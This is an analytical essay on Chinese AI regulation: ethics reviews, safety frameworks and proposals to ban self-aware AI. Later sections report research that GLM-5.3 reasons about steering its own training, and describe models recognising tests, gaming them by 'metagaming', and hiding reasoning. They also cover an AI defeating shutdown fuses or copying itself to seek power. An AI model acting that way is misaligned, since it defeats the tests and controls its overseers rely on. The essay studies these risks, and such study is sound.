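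An institution whose AI research involves ethically sensitive matters must have an ethics committee of at least seven people, some from outside the institution. The committee reviews each project before it begins and may approve it, send it back or refuse it. Some projects then need a second review by at least five experts chosen by a local government or ministry. An appendix to the rules lists seven kinds of work that need this second review, including the development of highly autonomous decision systems for use where safety or health is at risk.

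This item applies only to programs that are both highly autonomous and used in a dangerous setting. A program that reads chest scans and leaves the decision to a doctor would probably not need the experts, but one that chose and administered treatment by itself would need them. The item would not cover a self-aware program that wrote poetry, although Zhao would forbid that program and allow the one that treats patients.

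The *Measures for AI Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* of March 2026 contain the clearest official test of controllability. Reviewers must ask whether the model can handle unusual conditions and interference, whether users can "control, guide and intervene in" (控制、指导和干预) its basic operation, and whether its developers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

The test covers only what users can do. If the company made its diagnostic program able to reconsider its goals, the reviewers would not ask specifically about that ability. They might refuse the project because doctors could no longer guide the program. But the program could pass if it reconsidered its goals, told the doctor that it disagreed, and then did as the doctor said.

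Reviewers must also ask whether a project has scientific or social value and whether its aim improves human well-being. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei want assessors to ask much the same questions, and a committee that shared their views could refuse to approve the intelligent knife. China therefore already has a legal procedure for limited development in their sense, although the rules do not require a committee to consider whether the cook enjoys his work.

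The procedure has weaknesses. The first committee belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research, though a small company may hire an outside service centre instead. Each stage normally takes no more than 30 days from the time the reviewers accept the application, so even a highly autonomous system could pass both stages in about two months. Under the 2023 measures, the experts must also check that the first committee considered the country's need for technological development.

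China Electronics News lists the three kinds of AI work that need the second examination under the 2026 measures, all carried over from 2023. In addition to the autonomous decision systems, the list covers systems that join people to machines and strongly affect their behaviour, feelings or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide what society thinks. The government's worry about public opinion therefore leads to the same examination as its worry about autonomy.

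Providers of generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media already have to register with the authorities or obtain approval. If that process covers ethics, the project is exempt from the expert review. The exemption avoids checking the same thing twice, but it may also apply to the most capable general models, because companies usually offer them to the public as chatbots.

Reviewers generally re-examine approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list, and can suspend or end them. Anyone who starts a listed project without permission can be punished, and prosecuted if the act is also a crime. The measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

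### Self-awareness in the safety frameworks

In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, he called for continually improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The Initiative also repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control. It is a diplomatic proposal and is not binding on any country, including China. Zeng recommended it to the whole world in his conversation with Peng Fei in People's Daily (2026), just before he said that it was better to slow down a little, so he evidently saw no conflict between the Initiative and slowing down.

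*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), published by China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), develops the Initiative further. Its list of AI risks includes the danger that Zhao fears, a future system that gathers resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025), the committee classed this risk among the "derivative risks", the indirect effects of AI on society and the environment, along with unemployment, data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity. Zhao would prohibit self-awareness, but the committee treated it as one of several bad developments to watch for. Its members would also worry about a machine that copied itself and sought power without being self-aware,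 which puts them closer to Wang Yanyu than to Zhao.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs attributes the revision to how quickly AI changed in the intervening year, when language models turned into agents and small open models made AI available to many more people. The committee added a principle that combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. In China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun (王迎春) of the Shanghai AI Laboratory calls the change a "major leap" because the aim has moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He says the framework is also meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also see growing concern about loss of control in the framework.

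Companies do not have to follow either version. But SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) notes that the second version contains detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. The committee also writes China's cybersecurity standards and could draw on these recommendations. If future laws refer to those standards, some of the recommendations could become legal requirements.

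Zeng doubts that national rules are enough to keep AI under human control. In People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he said that an AI arms race would do incalculable harm. Making superintelligence safe for all of humanity would require international cooperation, he said, even if building the first one might not. He wants an efficient international body that can get its decisions carried out.

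### The official rules and the scholars' proposals

The scholars and the government differ both in what they would restrict and in what would happen to someone who disobeyed.

| Text or proposal | What it restricts | When | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | Use: AI must be controllable when people apply it | As AI develops | Ministries and local governments | None specified for loss of control |
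| 2019 principles and 2021 norms | Behaviour: AI must stay under human control | The whole life of a system | Developers, suppliers and users | None |
| 2023 and 2026 review measures | Research projects with ethical risks | Before work starts, then every 6 to 12 months | Ethics committees, and outside experts for listed projects | Refusal or suspension, and penalties under other laws |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Behaviour, in general terms | No date | Each government | None |
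| Safety frameworks | Behaviour: loss of control, among many other risks | Every stage of development and use | Developers and users | None |
| Zhao Tingyang | A property: self-awareness | Permanently | A world government | Not specified |
| Jiang Xiaoyuan | Dangerous technologies | Before anyone develops them | All countries together | None |
| Liu Yidong | The production of ruinous knowledge | Before the research | A national or international licensing authority | Loss of licence and a lifetime ban |
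| Wang Yanyu | Lines of research likely to do serious harm | Once the authorities recognise the danger | Authorities he does not name | Fines, loss of funding, prosecution |
| Wang Qian and Zhang Wei | Directions that leave people worse off | Before and during development | Technical specialists and ethicists | The work stops |
| Zeng Yi | The speed of the most powerful AI | Until safety work catches up | Laboratories or governments | None specified |
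| Wei Yidong | A property: a conscious mind | "When necessary" | Not specified | None |

The two sets of review measures are the only official texts that impose duties that can lead to punishment if broken. The State Council's plan binds the ministries and local governments that have to carry it out, but it contains no precise rule about control that a company could break, and the other texts are advisory.

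The review measures give Liu Yidong and Wang Yanyu part of what they wanted, since Chinese researchers now need permission for some projects and can lose it. But committees approve individual projects, rather than licensing researchers as Liu proposed, and reviewing experiments one at a time does not close a whole field. The 2023 appendix includes basic research on changing the genes of human embryos, whereas its items on AI concern the development of systems.

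A demand for control and a cap differ most clearly when safety research succeeds. Under a rule of controllability, developers may build any system that people know how to control, so better control methods let them build more capable systems. Zhao's cap does not change, because he would forbid a self-aware machine regardless of how capable it was. Under the controllability rule, a government that wants strong AI therefore has a reason of its own to fund safety research.

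Nobody has such a scale, and people may discover the true value of *k* only after exceeding it. Zhao's rule would require them to recognise self-awareness, but not to measure *k*.

### Whether "always under human control" is a cap

The 2021 wording sounds stricter than this. A requirement to ensure that AI is always under human control would work as a cap, because it would bar people from building any system they could not ensure would stay under control.

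Taken literally, "always" is too strict. If operators stop a system 1,000 times a year and its switch fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. No engineer can reduce that chance to zero, so a literal reading would rule out driverless cars and much factory machinery. A sensible regulator would instead set a minimum reliability, and set it higher where a failure would do more harm. A chatbot that sometimes fails to stop is a nuisance, but even one failure in a million attempts might be too many for a system that could then prevent anyone from ever stopping it.

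The regulator would also have to decide what counts as losing control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses of the term: a machine no longer works according to its rules or to what people want, or people can no longer operate and manage it. OpenAI's boat-racing program, which went round in circles, was out of control only in the first sense, because its makers could switch it off. Only the second sense resembles what the scholars fear, and a strict rule against the first would cover almost every program with a serious fault.

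Even a strict rule against the second would differ from Zhao's ban. The rule would allow a machine that questions its aims if it ran on a single guarded computer and people could stop it at any time, but Zhao would not. Zhao's ban would not apply to an agent that never questioned its aims, even if it broke the rule by copying itself from server to server faster than anyone could delete it. Both would prohibit super-AI, which Zhao thinks would by its nature end human control. An official who believed that engineers might learn to control super-AI would regard even that prohibition as temporary. The rule would then be nearly the same as the 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatories also want proof of controllability first.

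The Chinese government has not adopted this reading. Its strictest language on control is in the 2021 norms, which carry no penalty. The 2026 measures do carry penalties, but under them reviewers have to ask only whether users can control a system's basic operation. Neither text requires developers to prove that a more capable successor would also stay under control.

People can also keep legal control of an AI system but lose practical control because they depend on it. A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists still has the right to suspend the program that reads scans, but then nobody reads them. In its "AI Plus" opinions (2025), the State Council calls for AI to be "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and for new smart devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 90 per cent by 2030. The more fully such a plan succeeds, the more disruptive it becomes to switch AI off. Regulators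 could reduce the disruption by requiring hospitals to keep some radiologists, though such a rule would regulate hospitals rather than AI.

### Weng Chunlu's thresholds and fuses

Weng Chunlu, the Central Party School doctoral student who imagines an AI "Chernobyl", describes how engineers might put a bottom line into practice. The school trains senior officials, but his paper is a scholar's proposal, not policy. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) defines a system's safety threshold, the *k* in the comparison above, as the point in its development up to which people can still control its risks. Weng does not want to fix the threshold in advance, because a fixed limit would either hold the technology back needlessly or stop protecting people when conditions changed. He wants instruments to adjust it continually, based on the state of the system, its surroundings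 and the record of past accidents. Developers would have to justify each adjustment to outside examiners, and users would see the current safety level.

Weng then argues that designers should treat it as certain that an AI will break free and cause society to collapse. They should build in a monitor that follows the system's reasoning as well as its answers, an ethics module that the system cannot bypass, and a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like the fuse in a household circuit. A system that got out of control would destroy itself. This self-destruct device resembles Zhao's detonator, and Weng cites an essay by Zhao. But Zhao concluded that no such device could be trusted completely and that people should not build the machine, while Weng writes that his precautions do not limit technical progress.

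Weng's assumption that disaster is certain fits badly with that conclusion. An engineer who was certain that a bridge would collapse would not build it, even with a safety net. Weng probably means only that designers should prepare as if disaster were certain, which is good practice in a nuclear plant, but such preparation depends on how well the fuses work.

He asks for at least three different back-up methods for each danger, and for a simple offline program that could keep a city's water and power running if the main system failed. If each of three methods failed once in a hundred times, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million. That figure is reassuring for floods and worn parts, but a capable AI might find one trick that defeats all three. If the trick worked once in 200 attempts, the risk of losing all three would be about one in 200, and adding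 a fourth method open to the same trick would hardly reduce it. A physical cut-off avoids some tricks because it does not run on software, but it works only while the system stays where someone can cut its power.

Weng would also sort systems by what they can do. He puts any model that can write code by itself in the high-risk class and wants examiners to inspect its reasoning every month. By late 2026 that class would include every leading language model. Robots would require a deposit proportional to the greatest damage they could do, and developers would be responsible for extreme failures for life. These duties might limit development without forbidding anything by making some projects too expensive, but a rich company could still pay the deposit and continue.

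At the end of the paper he wonders whether a few people should live entirely apart from AI, like the "Wallfacers" (面壁人) in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, so that no machine could learn how they think. He admits that this sounds like science fiction. Under one of his more sober proposals, which would be about as hard to arrange, any region that detected an extreme risk could have particular functions of all similar systems frozen worldwide until experts had examined them. This would require an authority with the power to switch off software in every country. Zhao's ban also depends on an authority of this kind, and none exists yet.

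## Could a ban on self-awareness be applied to the AI of 2026?

If such an authority existed and had adopted Zhao's ban, its inspectors would need a way to tell which machines the ban covers. Qin Zizhong (秦子忠) (2022), who teaches at Hainan University, complains in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of AI and Its Limits") that Zhao defined only human self-awareness, without showing how a machine might acquire it or how anyone could test for it.

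Qin largely accepts the definition. Zhao's 2019 paper gave self-awareness two functions. First, a self-aware mind can put anything into words and think about it. Second, it can do the same with its own thinking, and so learn the rules it thinks by. Qin believes that computers already have a rich enough language for the first function, so a test has to look for the second.

The complaint is a little unfair to Zhao, who accepts a version of the Turing test in his later chapter. He says there that a machine able to answer questions with a human level of thought would count as a thinking species, for the same reason that he treated an all-purpose language as a warning sign. But Qin thinks the test mainly encourages programmers to get better at fooling the questioner. It also examines only how a machine deals with things outside itself.

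### Qin's forest ranger

Qin starts from the idea that a mind ranks its goals and the parts of itself by value, both separately and against each other. The rankings must cover every pair of options and be consistent, so a mind that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Qin tests what a machine does when pursuing its goal would damage it.

His example is a robot forest ranger called Azhi (阿智), which protects its teammates first, then wild animals, then trees. It values its program above its body, and its body above its arms. Each action gets one score from 0 to 10 for the goal and another from −10 to 0 for the robot.

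| Action | Goal | Robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step: 1 | 10 | −10 (program damaged) | 0 |
| First step: 2 | 6 | −1 (less efficient) | 5 |
| First step: 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First step: 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second step, after 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second step, after 3 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Second step, after 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test then runs as follows:

1. The examiners train the robot in a simulated forest and leave it free to form its own rankings.
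2. They offer it the first four actions. If it always takes action 1, it pursues its goal at any cost to itself, and Qin classes it as not self-aware.
3. They rule out the route that begins with action 4, because nobody wants a ranger that does nothing. Qin admits that this has nothing to do with self-awareness.
4. They watch which of the other two routes it settles on. The totals are equal, so a robot that keeps choosing action 2 and its sequel is giving weight to its own preservation. Qin counts this as self-awareness, at least in function.
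5. They give ordinary people the same task. If independent assessors can hardly tell the robot's performance from theirs, the robot passes.

Over both steps, the route through action 2 earns 11 for the goal and the robot loses 1, while the route through action 3 earns 13 and the robot loses 3. A robot choosing at random would take the safer route half the time, so the examiners would have to repeat the test. Ten safe choices in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

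But even if the robot chose the safer route every time, that would not show that it had thought about itself. Its programmers could produce the same behavior by multiplying damage by 1.1, which would give the safer route a score of 9.9 and the other 9.7. Qin requires the preference to come from training, not from the programmers. But rats also learn to avoid electric shocks, and nobody concludes from this that they have examined their aims.

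The test also makes the opposite mistake of classing self-aware agents as not self-aware. A firefighter who goes into a burning house to save others, knowing that she will die, has chosen action 1, yet she is as self-aware as anyone. This error is more serious for a ban, because a machine would look harmless to inspectors if it had decided, after thinking about its aims, that they were worth its own destruction, or if it had guessed what the inspectors were looking for.

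Qin offers the two steps only as an illustration. He says a real test may need more, and he leaves it to experimenters to build one. He also doesn't want the test used for a ban. He is cautiously optimistic that humans are too complex for a program to match as a whole, and he wants people to judge AI's progress objectively and intervene in moderation.

### A leading model before the regulator

A regulator deciding whether a leading language model of late 2026 falls under the ban could not use the ranger test as it stands, because the test involves losing arms and the model has none. She could instead look for three signs of self-awareness that Zhao's writings suggest: the machine goes beyond the rules people gave it, invents new ones, and reflects on its own system. The evidence comes from more than one model, so suppose hers has the mathematical ability of Anthropic's Claude and a habit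 researchers have found in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (智谱).

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct and proved the right statement. They had compared the statement using two independent tools and run the proof through several checkers. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) ("Lean Community Certifies AI's Conquest of the Riemann Hypothesis"), a version in words is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge published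 only the code and a four-page note.

Zhao anticipated this in the Berggruen chapter, where he wrote that AI would one day answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, but that this would still be "mere computation" because people had already contributed the thinking. That description fits the checking, since Lean accepts a step only if fixed rules of logic permit it. But knowing those rules is not enough to choose the right step, just as knowing the rules of chess is not enough to win. Alpöge supplied the approach and an analogy from a simpler problem. Claude then found ideas that he had not had, some in parts of number theory he did not know well, and a student who did the same would be credited with thinking.

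Zhao could still insist that whatever a computer does is computation. Then no machine would ever show the first sign, not even the super-AI he fears, so the sign would be useless to a regulator.

Zhao also made a prediction she can check. He wrote that a computer asked for the last decimal of pi would calculate forever, whereas a person sees that the question is hopeless and drops it. Any chatbot now replies that pi has no last decimal. Zhao made an exception for answers that people had supplied beforehand, and this one is in many textbooks, so she might ask for the last decimal of the square root of 7,403 instead. The chatbot will reply just as quickly that there isn't one.

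Whether an AI shows the second sign depends on which rules count. Claude helped invent mathematical methods, but it did not change the rules of Lean. Zhao cares about the rules that govern how the machine itself works. In a language model, these are mostly the billions of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts. An ordinary model does not change its weights while it answers questions, so in this respect it is still the kind of machine Zhao described.

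Whether a model could change its own weights depends on access as well as ability. It could do so if the company let it choose its own training examples and start the training program, but an identical copy without that access could not. The regulator could therefore forbid companies from letting a model decide how they train it or its successor. Inspectors could enforce much of this without a theory of the self, by checking which people and programs have permission to start a training run.

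The evidence on the third sign comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs, which makes similar ones more likely. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more common later, or considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future, and takes this into account when it acts. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. They had not tried to provoke it, and it occurred in scenarios that did not mention training or future models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, adds that some models describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

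A model that reasons like this is thinking about its own rules, which is a large part of what Zhao means by reflection. This also makes the second sign harder to judge, because a model that picks its answers for their effect on training may influence its later weights without any access to them. But Zhao describes a machine that examines its aims and rejects them, whereas GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad aims could protect them in the same way, by behaving well for as long as it thought it was in training.

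If the model's reasoning affects what it does, a regulator concerned with control has to take that reasoning seriously, even if the model is only repeating what it has read about how engineers train AI.

An inspector would also have to find the reasoning. If it appeared in one transcript in a thousand, an inspector who read 100 transcripts would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of it, and would need to read about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The regulator would then have to decide whether a model that reflects on itself once in a thousand conversations is self-aware.

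She also could not take the transcripts at face value. OpenAI has seen related reasoning, which it calls metagaming, and in some scenarios it was so elaborate that the researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in a test. A model may correctly identify a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, but wrongly conclude that the way to score well is to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. This makes Jiang's idea of machines that fail the Turing test on purpose seem less fanciful. A company that stood to lose its product could also train the model not to write such reasoning down, which might remove the evidence but not the reasoning itself.

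The regulator's verdict therefore depends on how she reads the ban.

| What the ban forbids | Evidence | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability beyond the rules people supplied | The Riemann proof | Banned, unless all computing counts as following rules, in which case no machine is ever banned |
| Reasoning about its own rules and aims | GLM-5.3's transcripts | Banned |
| Reasoning about them and being able to replace them | The same transcripts, and the model's access to its training | Allowed, so long as its influence on training stays indirect |
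| Felt experience | No accepted test | None possible |

The third row is closest to what Zhao means. It is also the reading under which a company could make a legal model illegal by changing its permissions, without making it more intelligent.

### Testing for felt experience

Wei Hui's legal line at "human consciousness" and Wei Yidong's advice against building a real mind would both cover felt experience, which Zhao's ban does not depend on. A regulator applying either would get little help from science. Lin Zuoquan (林作铨), the Peking University professor who wrote the 2025 essay on artificial consciousness, counts more than twenty scientific theories of consciousness, none of them generally accepted.

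He describes a large experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, that set two leading theories of consciousness against each other. Global workspace theory says that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it widely available, and predicts that the front of the brain will then work in step with the sensory areas. Integrated information theory says that consciousness depends on how tightly a system binds its information together, and predicts that signs of it will appear towards the back of the brain. Six laboratories tested these predictions with three methods of recording brain activity. They did not find the sustained synchrony at the back that integrated information theory predicted, and they also found no support for important predictions that global workspace theory made about the front. In the same year more than a hundred scholars attacked integrated information theory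 as pseudoscience, and its supporters replied in the same journal.

These disputes affect regulators because one country could ban a model that another, relying on a different theory, approves. Integrated information theory allows in principle that a complex enough electronic system could be conscious, while some philosophers hold that only living brains can be.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues have tried to work around the disagreement. They assume that consciousness is a matter of carrying out the right computations, then look in AI systems for properties that theories compatible with this assumption treat as signs of consciousness. A system with more of these properties is a stronger candidate. They judged that no existing system was conscious but that engineers might build one within decades. Lin objects that many philosophers reject the starting assumption, and that a system could meet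 any number of necessary conditions for consciousness without being conscious. Similarly, driving requires wheels, an engine and fuel, but a scrapyard can have all three without having a working car.

Asking the model would not settle the question either. It learned to talk about feelings from the writings of people who have them, so it could describe the sourness of a lemon whether or not it had ever tasted anything. Lin also cites a survey in which 67 per cent of people thought ChatGPT was conscious, although most experts think it isn't.

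Lin is nevertheless sure that today's AI is not conscious and will not be within ten years, but it is unclear how he knows. To rule consciousness out, he needs a condition that everyone accepts as necessary and that machines fail to meet. People who think consciousness is computation dispute the conditions he mentions, such as a body or a brain's physiology. The same question applies to Huang Tiejun's more guarded denial.

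The effect of a ban on felt experience would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. Neither companies nor the regulator could show whether a large model feels anything, so the ban would cover every large model if companies had to prove that their models feel nothing, and none if the regulator had to prove that they feel something.

### Banning the aim instead

A defender of the cap can reply that the regulator could ban research that aims to produce self-awareness, which would not require measuring anything in a finished machine. Grant applications, project plans and code contain evidence of researchers' aims, and courts routinely judge people's intentions. If Zhao is right that somebody would have to build self-awareness in, stopping the people who try would be enough.

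This is the best reply available, and such a ban would prohibit some proposed work. It would rule out one of the two approaches Lin considers practical for academic research, which is to add a structure for consciousness to existing language models. Qin suggests that an upgraded AlphaGo could learn to adjust its expectations if engineers gave it a value of its own to protect, and the ban might prevent that too. It would probably also forbid his ranger test, because the examiners train the robot in the hope that it will begin to look after itself. Safety researchers would again need an exemption.

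Companies also have ordinary reasons to want some of the same abilities. A model is more useful if it notices its own mistakes and changes its approach, and an engineer could honestly call this error correction. The regulator would have to decide when making a model check its work becomes making it examine itself.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case because nobody seems to have intended it to reason about its training. 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3* ("Testing GLM-5.3", 2026) reports Zhipu's statement that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from further training, with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed during this kind of training, out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward. A model that earns rewards by scoring well may learn to think about how the scoring works, and could then easily start to think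 about what the scoring does to the model itself. OpenAI also saw elaborate metagaming by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities. An inspector who read either company's plans in advance would have found an attempt to make a better model and no reason to stop it.

The explanation for GLM-5.3 is only a guess. Researchers could check it by looking for the same reasoning in GLM-5.2 and in copies of GLM-5.3 saved at different stages of training. If the reasoning came from text that both models were trained on, the companies would still not have intended it. Lin also discusses the possibility that a powerful enough system could develop something that functions like consciousness, though without feelings, even if nobody designed it to.

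The defender could widen the ban to cover recklessness. A company that knows what heavy reinforcement learning can produce cannot call the result an accident, just as a driver who speeds past a school cannot call hitting a child an accident. The law could make companies search their models' reasoning throughout training and publish what they find, as Højmark and Newman urge, and then stop training if the reasoning passed some limit. But that limit would apply to what the model does, so the regulator would again need a test. She might also have to restrict the method that, by Zhipu's account, produced all of GLM-5.3's improvement. This wider ban would limit how capable engineers could make AI, which Zhao's cap was supposed to avoid.

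He could also settle for the narrower rule about access, which would forbid anyone to put a model in charge of its own training. GLM-5.3 would be legal under that rule, since it only reasons about training that other people control. Inspectors could largely enforce the rule, and it would stop a company from deliberately taking this dangerous further step, but a model could still try to steer its training through its answers.

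## Why the proposals have had little effect on policy

The Chinese government has not publicly adopted even this narrow rule about access, let alone a ban on self-aware AI. It has written a great deal about AI since Jiang Xiaoyuan, Zhao and Liu Yidong began to warn about it, so some of their arguments might still have appeared in its documents.

### Traces in drafts and reports

Chinese regulations hardly ever cite scholars, so the absence of a scholar's name is weak evidence that a proposal had no influence. Scholars also send officials unpublished internal reports, and a proposal could reach a minister this way without leaving a public trace. Outsiders can check only the content of the rules, and none of the official texts on control discussed above bans self-aware AI or any other kind of AI.

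The closest equivalent to Liu Yidong's licence is in an unofficial draft. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Zhao works, published a model AI law, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under it, the government would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could research, develop or provide without a permit. Applicants would need emergency plans and staff trained in human supervision, and would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risk. The authorities could withdraw the permit after repeated accidents.

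Liu Yidong could have accepted most of this, but it would do little to address Zhao's concern. The authorities would choose which products to list using the same criteria that apply to a power station: how much the economy and society depend on it, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked it, tampered with it or stole it. A machine that revised its own aims without any intruder involved would not obviously belong on the list.

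Law professors wrote another draft, which appeared in March 2024. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out who is liable when people misuse AI, and would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws, AGORA notes that the draft pays special attention to "critical AI" and lists it as not enacted. In *人工智能法* ("The AI Law"), a forum on the future law, Yang Jianjun (杨建军), Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), Zhou Hui (周辉) and colleagues (2024) described the law's central aim as giving equal weight to safety and development.

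Zhao has had a clearer influence on a think-tank report, the 2026 proposal by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues for a contract with machines. They apply to AI his idea of an "existential event" (存在论事件), one large enough to change the structure of a civilisation and the way people live in it. One of their advisers works at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which drafts technical standards, so Zhao's vocabulary has at least reached a group with a link to people who write rules. Weng, at the Central Party School, also cites Zhao and then asks for thresholds and fuses. Yang's group and Weng accept Zhao's account of how serious AI is but leave out the ban he proposes. His 2019 paper is among the most cited in its journal, so obscurity does not explain the ban's lack of influence.

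### What the state promotes

Meanwhile, the government has been trying to expand the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 cover science, industry, consumption, public services and government. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 carry out "AI Plus" in full and put China in the lead in industrial uses of AI. The Committee also called for better laws and ethical standards to accompany this expansion, but it did not name any kind of AI that should not be built.

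State-funded institutes are also pursuing general AI by more than one route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same development zone. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi worked, joined the telecoms company Huawei and the zone's managers in a plan for "autonomously controllable AGI" (自主可控通用人工智能). Officials use the same adjective for chips that no foreign supplier can withhold, so it probably refers more to independence from foreign suppliers than to a reliable way of shutting the AI down. The zone also has a centre for brain science, a field that Chinese researchers have linked with AI since 2014.

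Peking University leads the other project. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), believes AI will become general only if it is "embodied", meaning it learns by acting in a real or simulated world instead of reading a fixed set of texts. His colleagues have built a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies and AI agents could learn. The researchers also give the AI values, partly to keep it in line with the Party's priorities and partly to make it explore on its own. Zhao thinks an AI that learned human values would be the most dangerous kind.

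Hannas and colleagues cite a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main science funder, as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. The passage they quote describes research on realistic simulations with many agents but does not name the Wuhan project, so it is weaker confirmation than they suggest. The work in Wuhan also does not show that anyone in government wants a self-aware machine. Zhao's original cap would have allowed general AI, so only his 2026 suggestion that people should do without it conflicts directly with what the institutes are trying to build.

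### Rivalry and the fear of falling behind

Chinese officials have published no account of considering and rejecting a cap. The pressures on them are often well documented, but whether a particular pressure kept the proposals out of policy has to be inferred. Any explanation also has to fit the fact that no major government has banned building self-aware AI. Fudan University's *放心与放大* (2026) ("Reassurance and Amplification") notes that three years of international calls for stricter supervision had no obvious effect, and that competition between models became fiercer.

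Most people would first point to rivalry with the United States, an explanation Lin Longnian gave Jiang in person in 2017. The State Council's plan of that year treats AI as a contest between countries. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable models, Wang Xingfu (汪行福) (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), called AI a key bargaining chip in geopolitics. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, a survey of Chinese doubters, says Xi Jinping may put competition with Washington before caution at home.

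That is a forecast, however, and some of the other evidence comes from American sources. Su and Jia report the view that any control on AI would make a country miss its chance or lose the contest, but the article they cite for it is by American writers on American military policy. It shows that the argument exists in both countries, but not who in Beijing acts on it.

Rivalry may also affect how officials interpret a warning. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries now compete to define the danger. When Americans talk about existential risk from "frontier models", they draw attention to Silicon Valley's products and make its companies indispensable to any solution. A Chinese official who reasons like this could take Zhao's warning as support for an American agenda, although Zhao reached it through the *Book of Changes*. Dong gives no example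 of an official interpreting the warning this way.

Fear of falling behind explains well why China has not adopted a pause or Liu Yidong's licences, which would slow Chinese laboratories while others carried on. It explains less well why China has not adopted Zhao's cap, because an army gains little from a machine that may reject its orders. A government afraid of losing a race can also propose that everyone stop, as China did with nuclear weapons on the day of its first nuclear test. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing could have proposed a joint ban on self-aware AI without weakening its position in the race, but it has not publicly done so, and fear of falling behind does not explain why.

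### Growth and jobs

China's leaders hope that AI will help an economy with an ageing population and a property slump, and that hope weighs against any proposal to limit AI. Fu quotes official descriptions of AI as a "new productive force" and a lead goose that other industries will follow.

Several Chinese economists doubt that AI will add much to economic growth. Fu puts spending on AI at less than 1 per cent of GDP, compared with 8 per cent for electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar panels together. Even if AI's share were 1 per cent, a 30 per cent rise in one year would directly add only 0.3 percentage points to growth. Supporters would expect the gain to come from making everything else more productive, but Wu Xiaoying (伍晓鹰) of Peking University says statisticians cannot yet see this, just as the economist Robert Solow once could not find the effect of computers in the productivity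 figures.

The economists who share Jiang Xiaoyuan's worry about jobs do not share his remedy. Cai Fang (蔡昉), a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says that technical progress does not trickle down into employment, which is close to what Jiang told the factory manager in 2017. Li Tao (李韬), of Beijing Normal University, asks for an "employment-first" strategy with better unemployment insurance and pensions. His proposal appeared in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, so the worry about jobs has clearly reached official circles, but as a question about welfare. Fu doubts that even the welfare will follow, since Xi has criticised Western-style benefits for making people lazy.

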